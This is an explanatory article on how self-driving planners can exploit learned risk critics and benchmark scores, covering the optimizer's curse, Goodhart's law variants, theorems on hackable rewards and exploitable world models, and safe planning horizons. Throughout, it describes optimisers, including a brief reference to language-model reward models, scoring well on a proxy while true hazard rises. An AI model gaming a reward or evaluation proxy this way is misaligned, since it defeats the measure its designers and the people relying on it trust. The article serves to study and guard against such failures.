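# How driving policies can exploit learned risk estimators

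## How driving systems use learned estimates of risk

A self-driving car comes up behind a delivery van parked half in its lane. The car's planner, the software that turns camera images and speed readings into a path to follow, proposes several trajectories for the next four seconds: wait behind the van, edge past it slowly, or swing wide across the centre line. A second neural network, trained on earlier driving data, rates the danger of each trajectory, and the car follows the one with the best rating. These ratings are predictions, since nobody has measured how dangerous each trajectory is.

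A policy, or planner, is a system that turns observations into driving actions or a planned trajectory. The true hazard is the actual probability and severity of harm when a given policy drives. It depends on the driver as well as the street, since the parked van is a greater hazard to a car that does not slow down than to one that crawls past. A risk critic, or risk estimator, is a learned model that predicts the hazard of a state, an action or a trajectory. The second network in the scene is a risk critic, also called a trajectory scorer because it rates whole trajectories, usually for progress and comfort as well as safety. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the one that matters. A risk critic's output becomes a proxy for the true hazard as soon as a training algorithm, a search or an engineer starts to minimise it.

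### Training, selection and monitoring

Designers use risk critics in three ways: to train a policy, to select among its plans, and to monitor it on the road.

During training, the critic's output becomes part of the objective. It can act as a reward, so that behaviour with lower predicted danger gets a higher reward, or as a constraint, so that the policy must keep predicted danger under a limit while making progress. Training changes the policy's parameters, so if the critic underestimates the danger of a manoeuvre, the finished policy may favour that manoeuvre wherever it drives. In *CLOVER*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a planner with a generator that proposes trajectories and a scorer that rates them. Late in training, the generator learns to reproduce the proposals that the scorer ranked highest, while another term in the objective discourages it from drifting away from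 its earlier output. The researchers chose this cautious scheme because a generator that simply maximises an imperfect score can exploit the scorer's errors.

CLOVER also uses the same scorer while the car is driving. Its generator produces 64 candidate trajectories, each a list of eight positions and headings half a second apart. The scorer predicts several subscores for every candidate, a fixed formula combines them, and the car takes the candidate with the highest total. The only optimisation at this stage is the search over the list, which changes no parameters and starts afresh at each planning step. A list of 64 varied trajectories gives the scorer more chances to rate one too highly than a list of three does. This kind of selection gained standing in 2024 through a public driving-planner contest with 143 teams. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that the winning entry predicted subscores for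 a set of sampled trajectories, weighed them together with a measure of similarity to human driving, and picked the best trajectory.

A runtime monitor checks the plan a policy has chosen without changing the policy's parameters. If predicted risk crosses a threshold, control passes to a fallback, which may be a simpler controller or just braking. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists several designs, including monitors that compare a planner's trajectory with the predicted motion of surrounding traffic. A learned monitor can be trained with very little supervision. *ReAP* (2026), which studies robot arms rather than cars, uses only the outcome of each attempt. Every moment of a successful attempt gets a risk label of 0, while the label rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a failed attempt. This removes the need to label when an attempt started to go wrong, but the linear rise is a guess about that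 timing.

Adding protective layers to a planner can substantially reduce incidents, even when the planner itself is unchanged. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) kept an existing camera-based planner frozen and added a decoder that takes account of road boundaries and a layer that responds to risk from nearby vehicles. The planner drove 3,625 simulated scenes with and without these additions, and the number of scenes with an incident fell by more than half when they were used. That figure is for both additions together, so it does not show how much the risk layer contributed.

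In the simplest arrangement, the policy is trained without the monitor and so has no chance to learn what the monitor misses. This is much of a monitor's appeal, but it is easily lost. If the policy keeps training with the monitor switched on, the learning algorithm can find risky actions that the monitor scores below its threshold. If the system can submit one plan after another until something passes, it is searching against the monitor, which then acts as a selector. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes an admission-type runtime in which a plan must reach a minimum driving score before the car may execute it. When no plan does, the car brakes conservatively. The braking does not have to meet the threshold, so this fallback comes with less assurance than the plans it replaces.

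### Why hazard has to be estimated

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, write down what an ideal warning system would compute:

V(o) = P(C = 1 | o)

Here o is an observation of the traffic situation, and C equals 1 if a collision follows in the near future. The formula covers the probability of a collision, not its severity. To learn V in the ordinary way, a network would need many observations, each labeled with the correct probability. No such labels exist, mainly because crashes are rare.

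Police in the United States reported an estimated 6,180,241 crashes in 2024 over roughly 3.29 trillion vehicle miles, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. That is about one crash every 533,000 miles. The datasets researchers use to train planners include the one behind the 2024 contest, which holds 120 hours of driving, or 3,600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. At the national rate, the chance that those miles include even one police-reported crash is on the order of one in a hundred.

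Studies designed to record crashes capture more of them, but still not enough. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) notes that SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary people driving their own cars, recorded only one to two thousand crashes over millions of miles, most of them minor. That is too few examples for a problem as complex as driving, where a crash can depend on the speeds and positions of several vehicles, the road layout, the light, the road surface and what each driver noticed. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) identifies this combination of rare events and an enormous range of possible situations as the root of the safety problem.

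The label on a recorded crash also does not show when the situation became dangerous, which a critic would need to learn. The label "ended in a collision" applies to the whole recording, so a frame from several seconds before the impact has the same label as the impact itself.

So researchers use substitutes, which traffic engineers call surrogate safety measures. Time-to-collision is among the most widely used, and *HERMES* (2026) traces it to work by Hayward in 1972. It is the time left before two road users collide if both keep their present course and speed. For one car following another in the same lane, *hia-gat* (2026) computes it as the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

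TTC = d / Δv

A car 20 metres behind another and travelling 5 metres per second faster has a time-to-collision of 4 seconds. Calculating this measure requires no crash data, and it has a value at every instant for any two tracked vehicles that are getting closer, so labels are no longer scarce.

A drawback of time-to-collision is that it does not measure the chance of a crash, because the formula assumes that drivers will not brake or steer, and in practice they do. Li, Cao and colleagues find no agreement on what a value between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds means for crash risk, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. They judge that such measures can rank situations by severity but cannot reliably quantify the risk.

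Another substitute is to predict where every nearby vehicle will go and check whether the predicted paths overlap with the system's own plan. But developers usually train such predictors to reduce average error, and dangerous cases are unusual enough that they barely affect the average. A system can also learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever is statistically unusual, but unusual situations are often harmless and some common ones are dangerous.

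Li, Zhong and colleagues train their critic on pairs of moments in which one is plainly riskier than the other, which requires less from the data than learning a probability for each moment. A pair might be a late and an early frame of a near-crash, or a dangerous encounter and an uneventful one. The method models the probability that situation a is riskier than situation b as σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the critic's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises R for the riskier member of each pair. The resulting scores rank situations but are not calibrated probabilities. They are sufficient for a selector, which only has to put candidates in order, but less useful for a constraint such as "no more than one collision in a million miles", because they are not tied to actual frequencies.

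### Open loop, closed loop and the NAVSIM scores

A critic's scores are not enough to show that a policy drives well, so the policy also has to be tested. In open-loop evaluation, the planner receives a recorded moment from a real drive and returns a plan, and the test scores that plan without feeding its consequences back to the planner. Older open-loop tests measured how far the plan strayed from the human driver's path. This measure is easy to run and repeatable, but it penalises safe plans that differ from the human's. It is also a poor measure of driving quality. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared seven planners and found no significant correlation between this distance and how well the planners drove in an interactive simulator.

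An interactive simulator runs in a closed loop, meaning that the policy's actions change what it observes next, as on a real road. If the car drifts 30 centimetres to the left, the next image comes from 30 centimetres further left, and small errors can build into large ones. Closed-loop tests catch such failures and show whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes. However, they are slow to run, and simulated camera images still differ from real ones.

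NAVSIM, the benchmark behind the 2024 contest, falls between these approaches. The planner receives real sensor data and produces one four-second trajectory, which it cannot revise. A short simulation then moves the car along that trajectory while all other traffic repeats its recorded motion, regardless of what the car does. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the result measures a single plan against a fixed future and doesn't measure performance on a long drive among road users who react.

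The benchmark turns each simulated run into a number between 0 and 1, the PDM Score or PDMS, which takes its name from a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The two factors in front are penalties. NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0 if it is to blame for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise. The bracket is a weighted mean of three subscores. EP (ego progress, where "ego" means the car under test) compares the distance covered along the route with the distance the rule-based planner could safely have covered. TTC is 0 if time-to-collision falls below a threshold at any step and 1 otherwise. C (comfort) checks acceleration and jerk against fixed limits.

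Take the trajectory that swings wide round the van. Suppose that it hits nothing, stays on the road, keeps its distance from oncoming traffic and rides smoothly, but makes only 80 percent of the reference progress. Then

PDMS = 1 × 1 × (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 11/12 ≈ 0.917

or 91.7 on the hundred-point scale that most papers use. If the car clips the van, the score is 0 however good the rest of the plan. If an oncoming car brings time-to-collision under the threshold for a single step, the score drops to 6/12, or 0.5. The weights also imply a rate of exchange. A plan that stays put behind the van, with no progress and a perfect safety margin, scores 7/12. So does a plan that makes full progress and breaks the time-to-collision limit on the way.

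The benchmark multiplies the subscores within each scene and then averages the products over scenes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns that averaging the subscores first and then multiplying them gives a different result. With two scenes, one perfect and one in which the car both crashes and leaves the road, the benchmark's method gives 0.5. Under the other method, each of the two penalties averages 0.5, so their product is 0.25.

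On NAVSIM's standard test scenes, a car that holds its speed and heading gets a PDMS of 20.6, and the recorded human drivers get 94.8. The best of the established planners compared in the original paper scored about 84, and the winner of the 2024 contest scored 91.3. CLOVER reaches 94.5, nearly matching the human drivers on this measure. The measure has limits, which its developers acknowledge. A high PDMS does not always mean good closed-loop driving, because the simulation leaves out other traffic's reactions and the accumulation of errors. The score also ignores traffic lights and stop signs, and it gives little weight to what happens behind the car, since it does not penalize a car for being struck from the rear.

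The second version of the benchmark addresses part of this. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced it together with an extended score, EPDMS. The extended score adds two penalties, for driving in the wrong direction and for running a red light, and replaces the single comfort term with lane keeping and two measures of comfort. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes it out:

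EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC is driving-direction compliance, TLC is traffic-light compliance, and LK is lane keeping. HC and EC are the comfort terms, and EC depends on whether successive plans are consistent. Cao and colleagues also added a filter that ignores a planner's violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. Without the filter, the wide swing across the centre line could lower the DDC score even where every sensible driver would do the same.

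The other change, called pseudo-simulation or pseudo-closed-loop evaluation, brings the test closer to a closed loop. In the first stage, the planner drives four seconds from the real recording, now among simulated vehicles that react to it. In the second, it plans again from artificial viewpoints rendered beforehand at positions near where the human driver ended up, up to two metres to either side and at various distances along the road. Viewpoints closer to where the planner's first trajectory ended get more weight. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores, so a planner that drives well only from the human's exact position scores lower.

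Two studies compared these scores with closed-loop performance in simulation. Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners through both their test and an interactive simulator, and found a correlation of 0.89, against 0.83 for the single-stage version of the test. Wang and colleagues compared the original PDMS with driving scores in a different simulator and found a rank correlation of 0.90, though their sample was only eight recent planners. In that sample, progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop results, while collision avoidance alone had only 0.45. One likely reason is that nearly all of these planners scored around 98 or above on collision avoidance, so their scores varied little. Another is that the simulator penalises slow driving.

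Such correlations, measured on planners as their developers built them, may not hold once a planner is trained on the score itself, as many now are. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examines that case. A scorer like CLOVER's cannot compute PDMS on the road, because the formula needs the future positions of other vehicles, so it predicts PDMS from camera images. Its output is therefore an estimate of a driving score that is itself only a proxy for true hazard, and both steps can introduce error.

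Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning about such arrangements: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further does not help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relays a list of at least four mechanisms that can produce the effect.

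For driving, the adage leaves open how far the true hazard falls when a policy optimises against a learned estimate of danger, and at what point the hazard starts to rise instead. A risk critic can have a blind spot that no policy ever enters, and a policy that does enter it may still hit nothing, through luck or other drivers' care. Evidence that a blind spot exists is therefore not evidence that a policy has entered it, and neither is evidence that anyone was injured.

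## Why selecting for low estimated risk can raise the true hazard

Even if a critic's estimates are right on average, a planner that always takes the option with the lowest estimated risk can underestimate the risk it is taking. Among many candidates, the option with the lowest estimate usually has an estimate that is too low. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. When many bidders make unbiased guesses at the value of the same item, the highest bidder has probably guessed too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, extended the idea to any decision that ranks options by imperfect estimates and takes the top one. Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero, and estimates with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker overestimates the value of the chosen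 option by 0.85 on average.

The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best option often has the highest estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects a simulation error in the original paper and shows that the effect fades more slowly than first reported. When true values are one unit apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time, and the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. When they are three units apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 98 percent of the time and the average shortfall is 0.07.

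### The best of 64 trajectories

The same arithmetic applies to a planner that proposes 64 trajectories and picks the one its critic rates safest. Hazards differ by factors rather than fixed amounts, so it helps to use log-risk, the natural logarithm of a trajectory's hazard relative to that of a typical candidate. A typical candidate has a log-risk of 0. A log-risk of 1 means about 2.7 times the typical hazard, and −1 means the typical hazard divided by about 2.7.

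Suppose the candidates' true log-risk T is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic's estimate is S = T + e, where the error e is independent of T and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 2 and standard deviation about 1.41.

The next step is to find how low the lowest of 64 such estimates falls. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

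m(n) ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 64 this comes to 2.34. The distribution is symmetric, so the lowest estimate averages −2.34 × 1.41 = −3.31.

Half of the variance in S comes from real differences between trajectories and half from error. On average, then, half of any deviation from zero is real:

E[T | S] = S × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)) = S / 2

The chosen trajectory therefore has an average true log-risk of −1.66, and the critic's estimate is too low by 1.66. Since e^1.66 is about 5.2, the critic understates the risk of the chosen trajectory roughly fivefold, even though its estimates are unbiased across all 64 candidates.

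The choice is still a good one. A log-risk of −1.66 corresponds to about a fifth of the typical hazard, while a perfect critic would have found a trajectory with about a tenth. Longer lists improve the choice and worsen the estimate at the same time:

| Candidates | Average lowest estimate | True log-risk of that pick | Risk understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.20 | −0.60 | 1.8 |
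| 8 | −2.01 | −1.01 | 2.7 |
| 64 | −3.31 | −1.66 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | −4.58 | −2.29 | 9.9 |

With errors of this kind, searching over more plans does no harm unless someone relies on the risk estimate itself. For example, if a runtime monitor accepts any plan with an estimated log-risk below −3, and the planner submits the best of 64, the accepted plans will be several times more dangerous than expected from the threshold. A critic that learns from its own lowest estimates can also accumulate this error across updates, a known problem with cost critics.

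The calculation assumes that the 64 errors are independent, but in a real planner they are not, because all the candidates start from the same camera image. If the critic has missed a cyclist, it may underestimate the risk of every trajectory near the cyclist by a similar amount. An error common to all the candidates does not change their order, so it creates no selection effect, although it can still let an unsafe trajectory pass a risk threshold. Choosing among 64 similar trajectories therefore produces the same selection effect as choosing among a smaller number of independent ones.

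### Errors that grow where data are thin

The first example also assumes that the critic is equally accurate for every candidate. A learned critic is usually less accurate off-distribution, on trajectories unlike its training data. Suppose 8 of the 64 trajectories are unfamiliar in this way. They are more dangerous on average, with a mean true log-risk of 1, and the critic's error for them has a standard deviation of 3. The other 56 are familiar, with a mean true log-risk of 0 and an error standard deviation of 0.3. True log-risk still has a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

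The estimates for the familiar trajectories have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.09) = 1.04, and the lowest of the 56 is about −2.4 on average. The estimates for the unfamiliar trajectories have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9) = 3.16, so the lowest of the 8 is 1 − 1.42 × 3.16 = −3.5 on average. In about 70 percent of draws, an unfamiliar trajectory has the lowest estimate, so the policy selects it.

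When that happens, the winning estimate averages −4.4. Only a tenth of the variance in these estimates reflects real differences, so the average true log-risk of the winner is

1 + (−4.4 − 1) / 10 = +0.46

The familiar trajectory with the lowest estimated risk has a true log-risk of about −2.2. The car instead chose a trajectory that is more than ten times as hazardous and also more dangerous than a familiar trajectory picked at random.

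Over all draws, including the 30 percent in which the car picks a familiar trajectory, its average log-risk is about −0.4. This is lower than the average for a random choice from the 64, which would be slightly above zero, but much higher than the −2.2 the car would have had if the planner had never proposed the eight unfamiliar trajectories. Adding them raised the hazard about sixfold, even though the car did not have to choose any of them.

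Training can exploit the critic more than a search over a fixed list can, because training can change which trajectories the planner proposes. If all 64 candidates are familiar, the lowest estimated log-risk averages −2.4, and the selected trajectory's true log-risk is −2.2. Suppose that training shifts the planner until all 64 are unfamiliar. The lowest estimate falls to −6.4, while the true log-risk rises to about +0.3. The estimated risk has fallen more than fiftyfold, while the true hazard has grown about twelvefold.

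In theory, searching more of the unfamiliar trajectories would eventually turn up a safe one. But an unfamiliar candidate would need a risk estimate of about −31 to be as good a choice as the best familiar one, and it would take more than 10²³ unfamiliar candidates to produce an estimate that low.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, named this combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse". *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes it using a proxy U and the true values V. An agent that optimises U will tend to end up where U exceeds V, even if U is an unbiased estimate of V at every point. This requires no intent to cheat, because U is unusually likely to be too high where it is very high. In the entry's example, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard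 deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The agent will pick one of the losing actions about nine times in ten.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, then comparing the corrected estimates. In the second driving example, this changes an unfamiliar trajectory's estimate from −4.4 to +0.46, so any reasonably good familiar trajectory ranks ahead of it. The correction works only if the designer knows which trajectories are unfamiliar and how large the errors in their estimates are. A system that learns these error sizes from data will get some of them wrong, and Arbital points out that the search will then favour options whose uncertainty the system has underestimated.

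### Heavy-tailed errors

The difference between the two examples raises a general question: under what conditions does harder optimisation of a proxy stop helping, or start to hurt? Part of the answer comes from Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal (here, safety) and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. If G and ξ are jointly normal, and one keeps only the candidates whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal among them is approximately

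E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this is m/2, the same halving as in the first driving example. The sign depends on a + c, which is the covariance between the goal and the proxy. So in a jointly normal world, any proxy that has a positive correlation with safety will keep delivering more safety, however hard one selects on it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, because the correlation within the selected group falls towards zero while the goal keeps rising.

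This is reassuring only where the normal distribution holds. It doesn't hold in the second driving example, which mixes two groups with very different errors. It also fails if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them alone is very large. A very good score then mostly indicates a very large error.

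In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results for a proxy whose error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the true value a lighter one, raising the selection threshold on the proxy eventually brings the average true value back to its level without selection. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound as the threshold rises. Whether a proxy remains useful under strong selection can therefore depend on its most extreme errors, which ordinary testing rarely samples.

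The path between the two ends matters as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated it for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error with a power-law tail. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal first rises, then drops sharply and returns to its starting level. In their illustration the error is so small that the proxy's overall correlation with the goal exceeds 0.9999. From such cases they draw a rough rule, that with thick-tailed errors it can be counter-productive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than

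α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all candidates. For ρ = 0.9 the limit is about the top half, and for ρ = 0.99 it is the top 14 percent. Choosing the best of 64 keeps less than 2 percent, which by this rule would call for a correlation of about 0.9999. The correlations of about 0.9 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop driving fall far short of that, but they describe differences between planners rather than between trajectories, and the rule does not apply if the errors have light tails.

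Independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection, but they can't make the selected group worse than the candidates as a whole, because a safer candidate has at least as good a chance of clearing the threshold as a more dangerous one, whatever the distribution of the error. Selection can raise the hazard above that of an unselected candidate only if the errors depend on the danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error has its heaviest tail where the goal is at its worst, optimising the proxy can drive the average goal down without limit, even when the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Such a dependence is plausible in driving, because critics are trained on so few dangerous situations. But in one dependent case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, the goal collapses faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail is not always worse.

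There is little direct evidence on how heavy these tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks that score text written by language models. They plotted the scores of tens of thousands of text samples, some random and some written by a language model, and searched for inputs with extreme scores. Most of the distributions looked close to normal and one was ambiguous. These results are mildly reassuring for those two networks, but they carry over poorly to a critic that reads camera images and has to recognise rare collisions.

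Many driving scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits the size of their errors, but a critic can still make the largest possible error by rating a certain crash as a perfect drive. Suppose it does this for one trajectory in a hundred. A test on randomly chosen trajectories would find the critic right 99 percent of the time. However, the chance that a list of candidates contains at least one such trajectory is 3 percent for 3 candidates, 47 percent for 64, and nearly 100 percent for 1,000.

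### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, two of which appear in the examples so far. The first 64-trajectory example is a case of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on a proxy also selects for the noise in it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the options that score highest on it.

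In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This may happen because the model was too simple. For example, a critic fitted to motorway traffic moving at 80 to 130 kilometres an hour learns that slower cars have less severe crashes, and a straight line may fit those data well. A planner that minimises the critic's output would slow to a crawl, where the main danger is traffic from behind. Extremal Goodhart can also occur when the model is accurate for the conditions it was fitted to, but those conditions change. A harder swerve gives more clearance from an obstacle until the tyres reach the limit of their grip and the car slides. A search for the greatest predicted clearance will pass that limit if the critic was fitted only to gentler swerves.

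Causal Goodhart occurs when acting directly on a proxy breaks the connection that made it informative. Attentive drivers tend to stay near the middle of their lane and to avoid crashes, so a critic trained on human driving could learn to rate centred cars as safe. A policy that holds the centre line exactly will then score well without the attention that explained the correlation, and it will score badly if it moves aside to give a cyclist room. This can happen even if the critic has measured the correlation perfectly.

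Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. If a regulator approves driving systems according to a known risk estimator, a supplier can tune its system to that estimator without reducing other dangers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect when the incentive itself causes the gaming, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Pedestrians who discover that a car stops at the slightest predicted risk also have a reason to step out in front of it, which puts the car in situations that were rare when its critic was trained.

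Like an adversary, a policy under training can end up at precisely the critic's weak points, but it has no competing goal. The regressional and extremal mechanisms are enough to explain the result. They often occur together, but distinguishing them is useful because they call for different responses. Shrinking the estimates helps against noise, and more data from unusual situations can help against a change of regime. Neither will repair a critic whose estimates depend on a by-product of safe driving rather than its cause.

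### Hackable rewards

The statistical results describe what happens on average when someone selects from a given distribution. A separate line of theory drops the distribution and asks whether a proxy can ever be safe to optimise, whatever the path an optimiser takes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the basic definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) the same quantity under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

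J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy reward never makes the true outcome worse.

A small disagreement is enough to make a proxy hackable. Suppose that the true value of a driving policy is its progress minus 10 times its hazard, and that the proxy uses a weight of 8. Policy A has progress 0.80 and hazard 0.01, and policy B has progress 0.89 and hazard 0.02:

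| | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72 |
| Policy B | 0.89 − 0.20 = 0.69 | 0.89 − 0.16 = 0.73 |

The proxy favours B, which has twice the hazard and a slightly lower true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable when the set of policies is rich enough. Their theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions and the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that policy's. On such a set, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A proxy that gives every policy the same value is useless for choosing between them.

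The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so both rewards are linear functions of these counts. When the slopes of two linear functions point in different directions, there is always a direction in which one rises while the other falls, and a rich enough set of policies allows a step in that direction. The theorem still holds when the set is restricted to all policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score, or to all policies that are almost deterministic.

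Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues show that, on these sets, every true reward has at least one proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to it. In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen), which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms strictly above a better one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A later paper made a small correction to the theorem, adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

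A selector that picks from a fixed list of trajectories is closer to the finite case, while a neural network is closer to the open one because training can adjust its action probabilities continuously. The finite theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, which gives a designer no reason to think that a critic learned from driving data will be unhackable.

### Exploitable world models

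A planner can also go wrong with a perfect reward if it mispredicts what its actions will do. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will develop under a given action. If it wrongly predicts that an oncoming car will make room, a plan that scores well in the simulator may end in a collision. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) extends the definition of hacking to this case. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, the real one and the learned one. The pair is exploitable if some policy π has a higher value than another policy π′ in reality but a lower value in the simulator.

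The first result covers the set of all non-stationary policies, which can act differently at different times. On this set, any two transition models that rank policies differently are exploitable, unless one of them gives all policies the same value. The argument is one that Skalse and colleagues had used for rewards. If the two models were not exploitable, some policy would be best under both and another would be worst under both. A mixture of these two policies flips a weighted coin at the start of the drive and follows one or the other throughout. As the weight on the best policy goes from 0 to 1, the value of the mixture rises steadily from worst to best under both models.

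Any other policy can be compared with these mixtures. Suppose a policy is equivalent to a 40 percent mixture under one model and a 60 percent mixture under the other. A 50 percent mixture is then better than the policy under the first model and worse under the second, which is an inversion. The two models avoid inversions only if they assign every policy the same matching mixture, in which case they rank all policies alike.

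The result is harder to prove for stationary policies, which respond to a state in the same way whenever it occurs, because a policy that flips a coin once at the start is not stationary. The proof for hackable rewards does not transfer either, since a policy's value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The 2026 paper instead compares gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy raises its value fastest. If the gradients under the two models are not aligned at some point, a small step can raise one value and lower the other. If they are aligned everywhere, the models must rank all policies identically. As with rewards, two models that rank policies differently are therefore exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, including the set of nearly optimal policies, apart from the trivial case of constant value.

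The parallel fails for finite sets of policies, where there is no general guarantee that a world model can rank policies differently from reality and still be unexploitable. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies, of which one earns the reward at every step, one never earns it, and one earns it some of the time. The three policies rank in the same order whatever the transition probabilities, so no model can rank them differently from reality. The guarantee therefore fails even though no exploitation occurs in this example. Whether some condition on the task would restore the guarantee remains an open question.

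These theorems establish only that an inversion exists somewhere in a set of policies, not that training will reach it. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts a policy that is excellent in reality but poor on the proxy, which an optimiser is unlikely to find and which would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Evidence that training does find inversions comes from experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built flawed proxies for several environments and found hacking in five of nine settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise finds that the true reward often falls under continued optimisation. The theorems also do not measure damage. In the example with policies A and B, optimising the proxy lowers the true value by 0.01, and the definition treats that the same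 as a fatal crash.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε to account for the size of the damage. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Small inversions no longer count, so avoiding ε-exploitability is a weaker requirement that can be met.

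Whether a model meets it depends on its accuracy and on how far ahead the planner looks. Let δ be the largest gap between the two models' predictions for any state and action, measured as total variation distance, the greatest difference in the probability they assign to any event. It is 0 if the models agree completely and 1 if they predict entirely different outcomes. The planner multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so that its effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.9, for instance, it looks about 10 steps ahead. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, there is no inversion larger than ε as long as the effective horizon is at most

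H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

The paper calls H the safe horizon. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ). Because of the square root, doubling the horizon takes a model about four times as accurate. Some values of H, in steps, are:

| Largest model error δ | Tolerance ε = 1 | Tolerance ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 3.7 |
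| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 32 |

The middle column looks generous because its tolerance of 1 is an entire step's reward, which is a lot in driving. Suppose that each safe step earns 1, a crash forfeits all later reward, and the effective horizon is 8 steps. At half a second per step, that is the four seconds that many planners look ahead. A tolerance of 0.001 then corresponds to a difference of about one in 8,000 in the chance of an immediate crash. Guaranteeing that tolerance over this horizon would require δ to be below about 0.00002.

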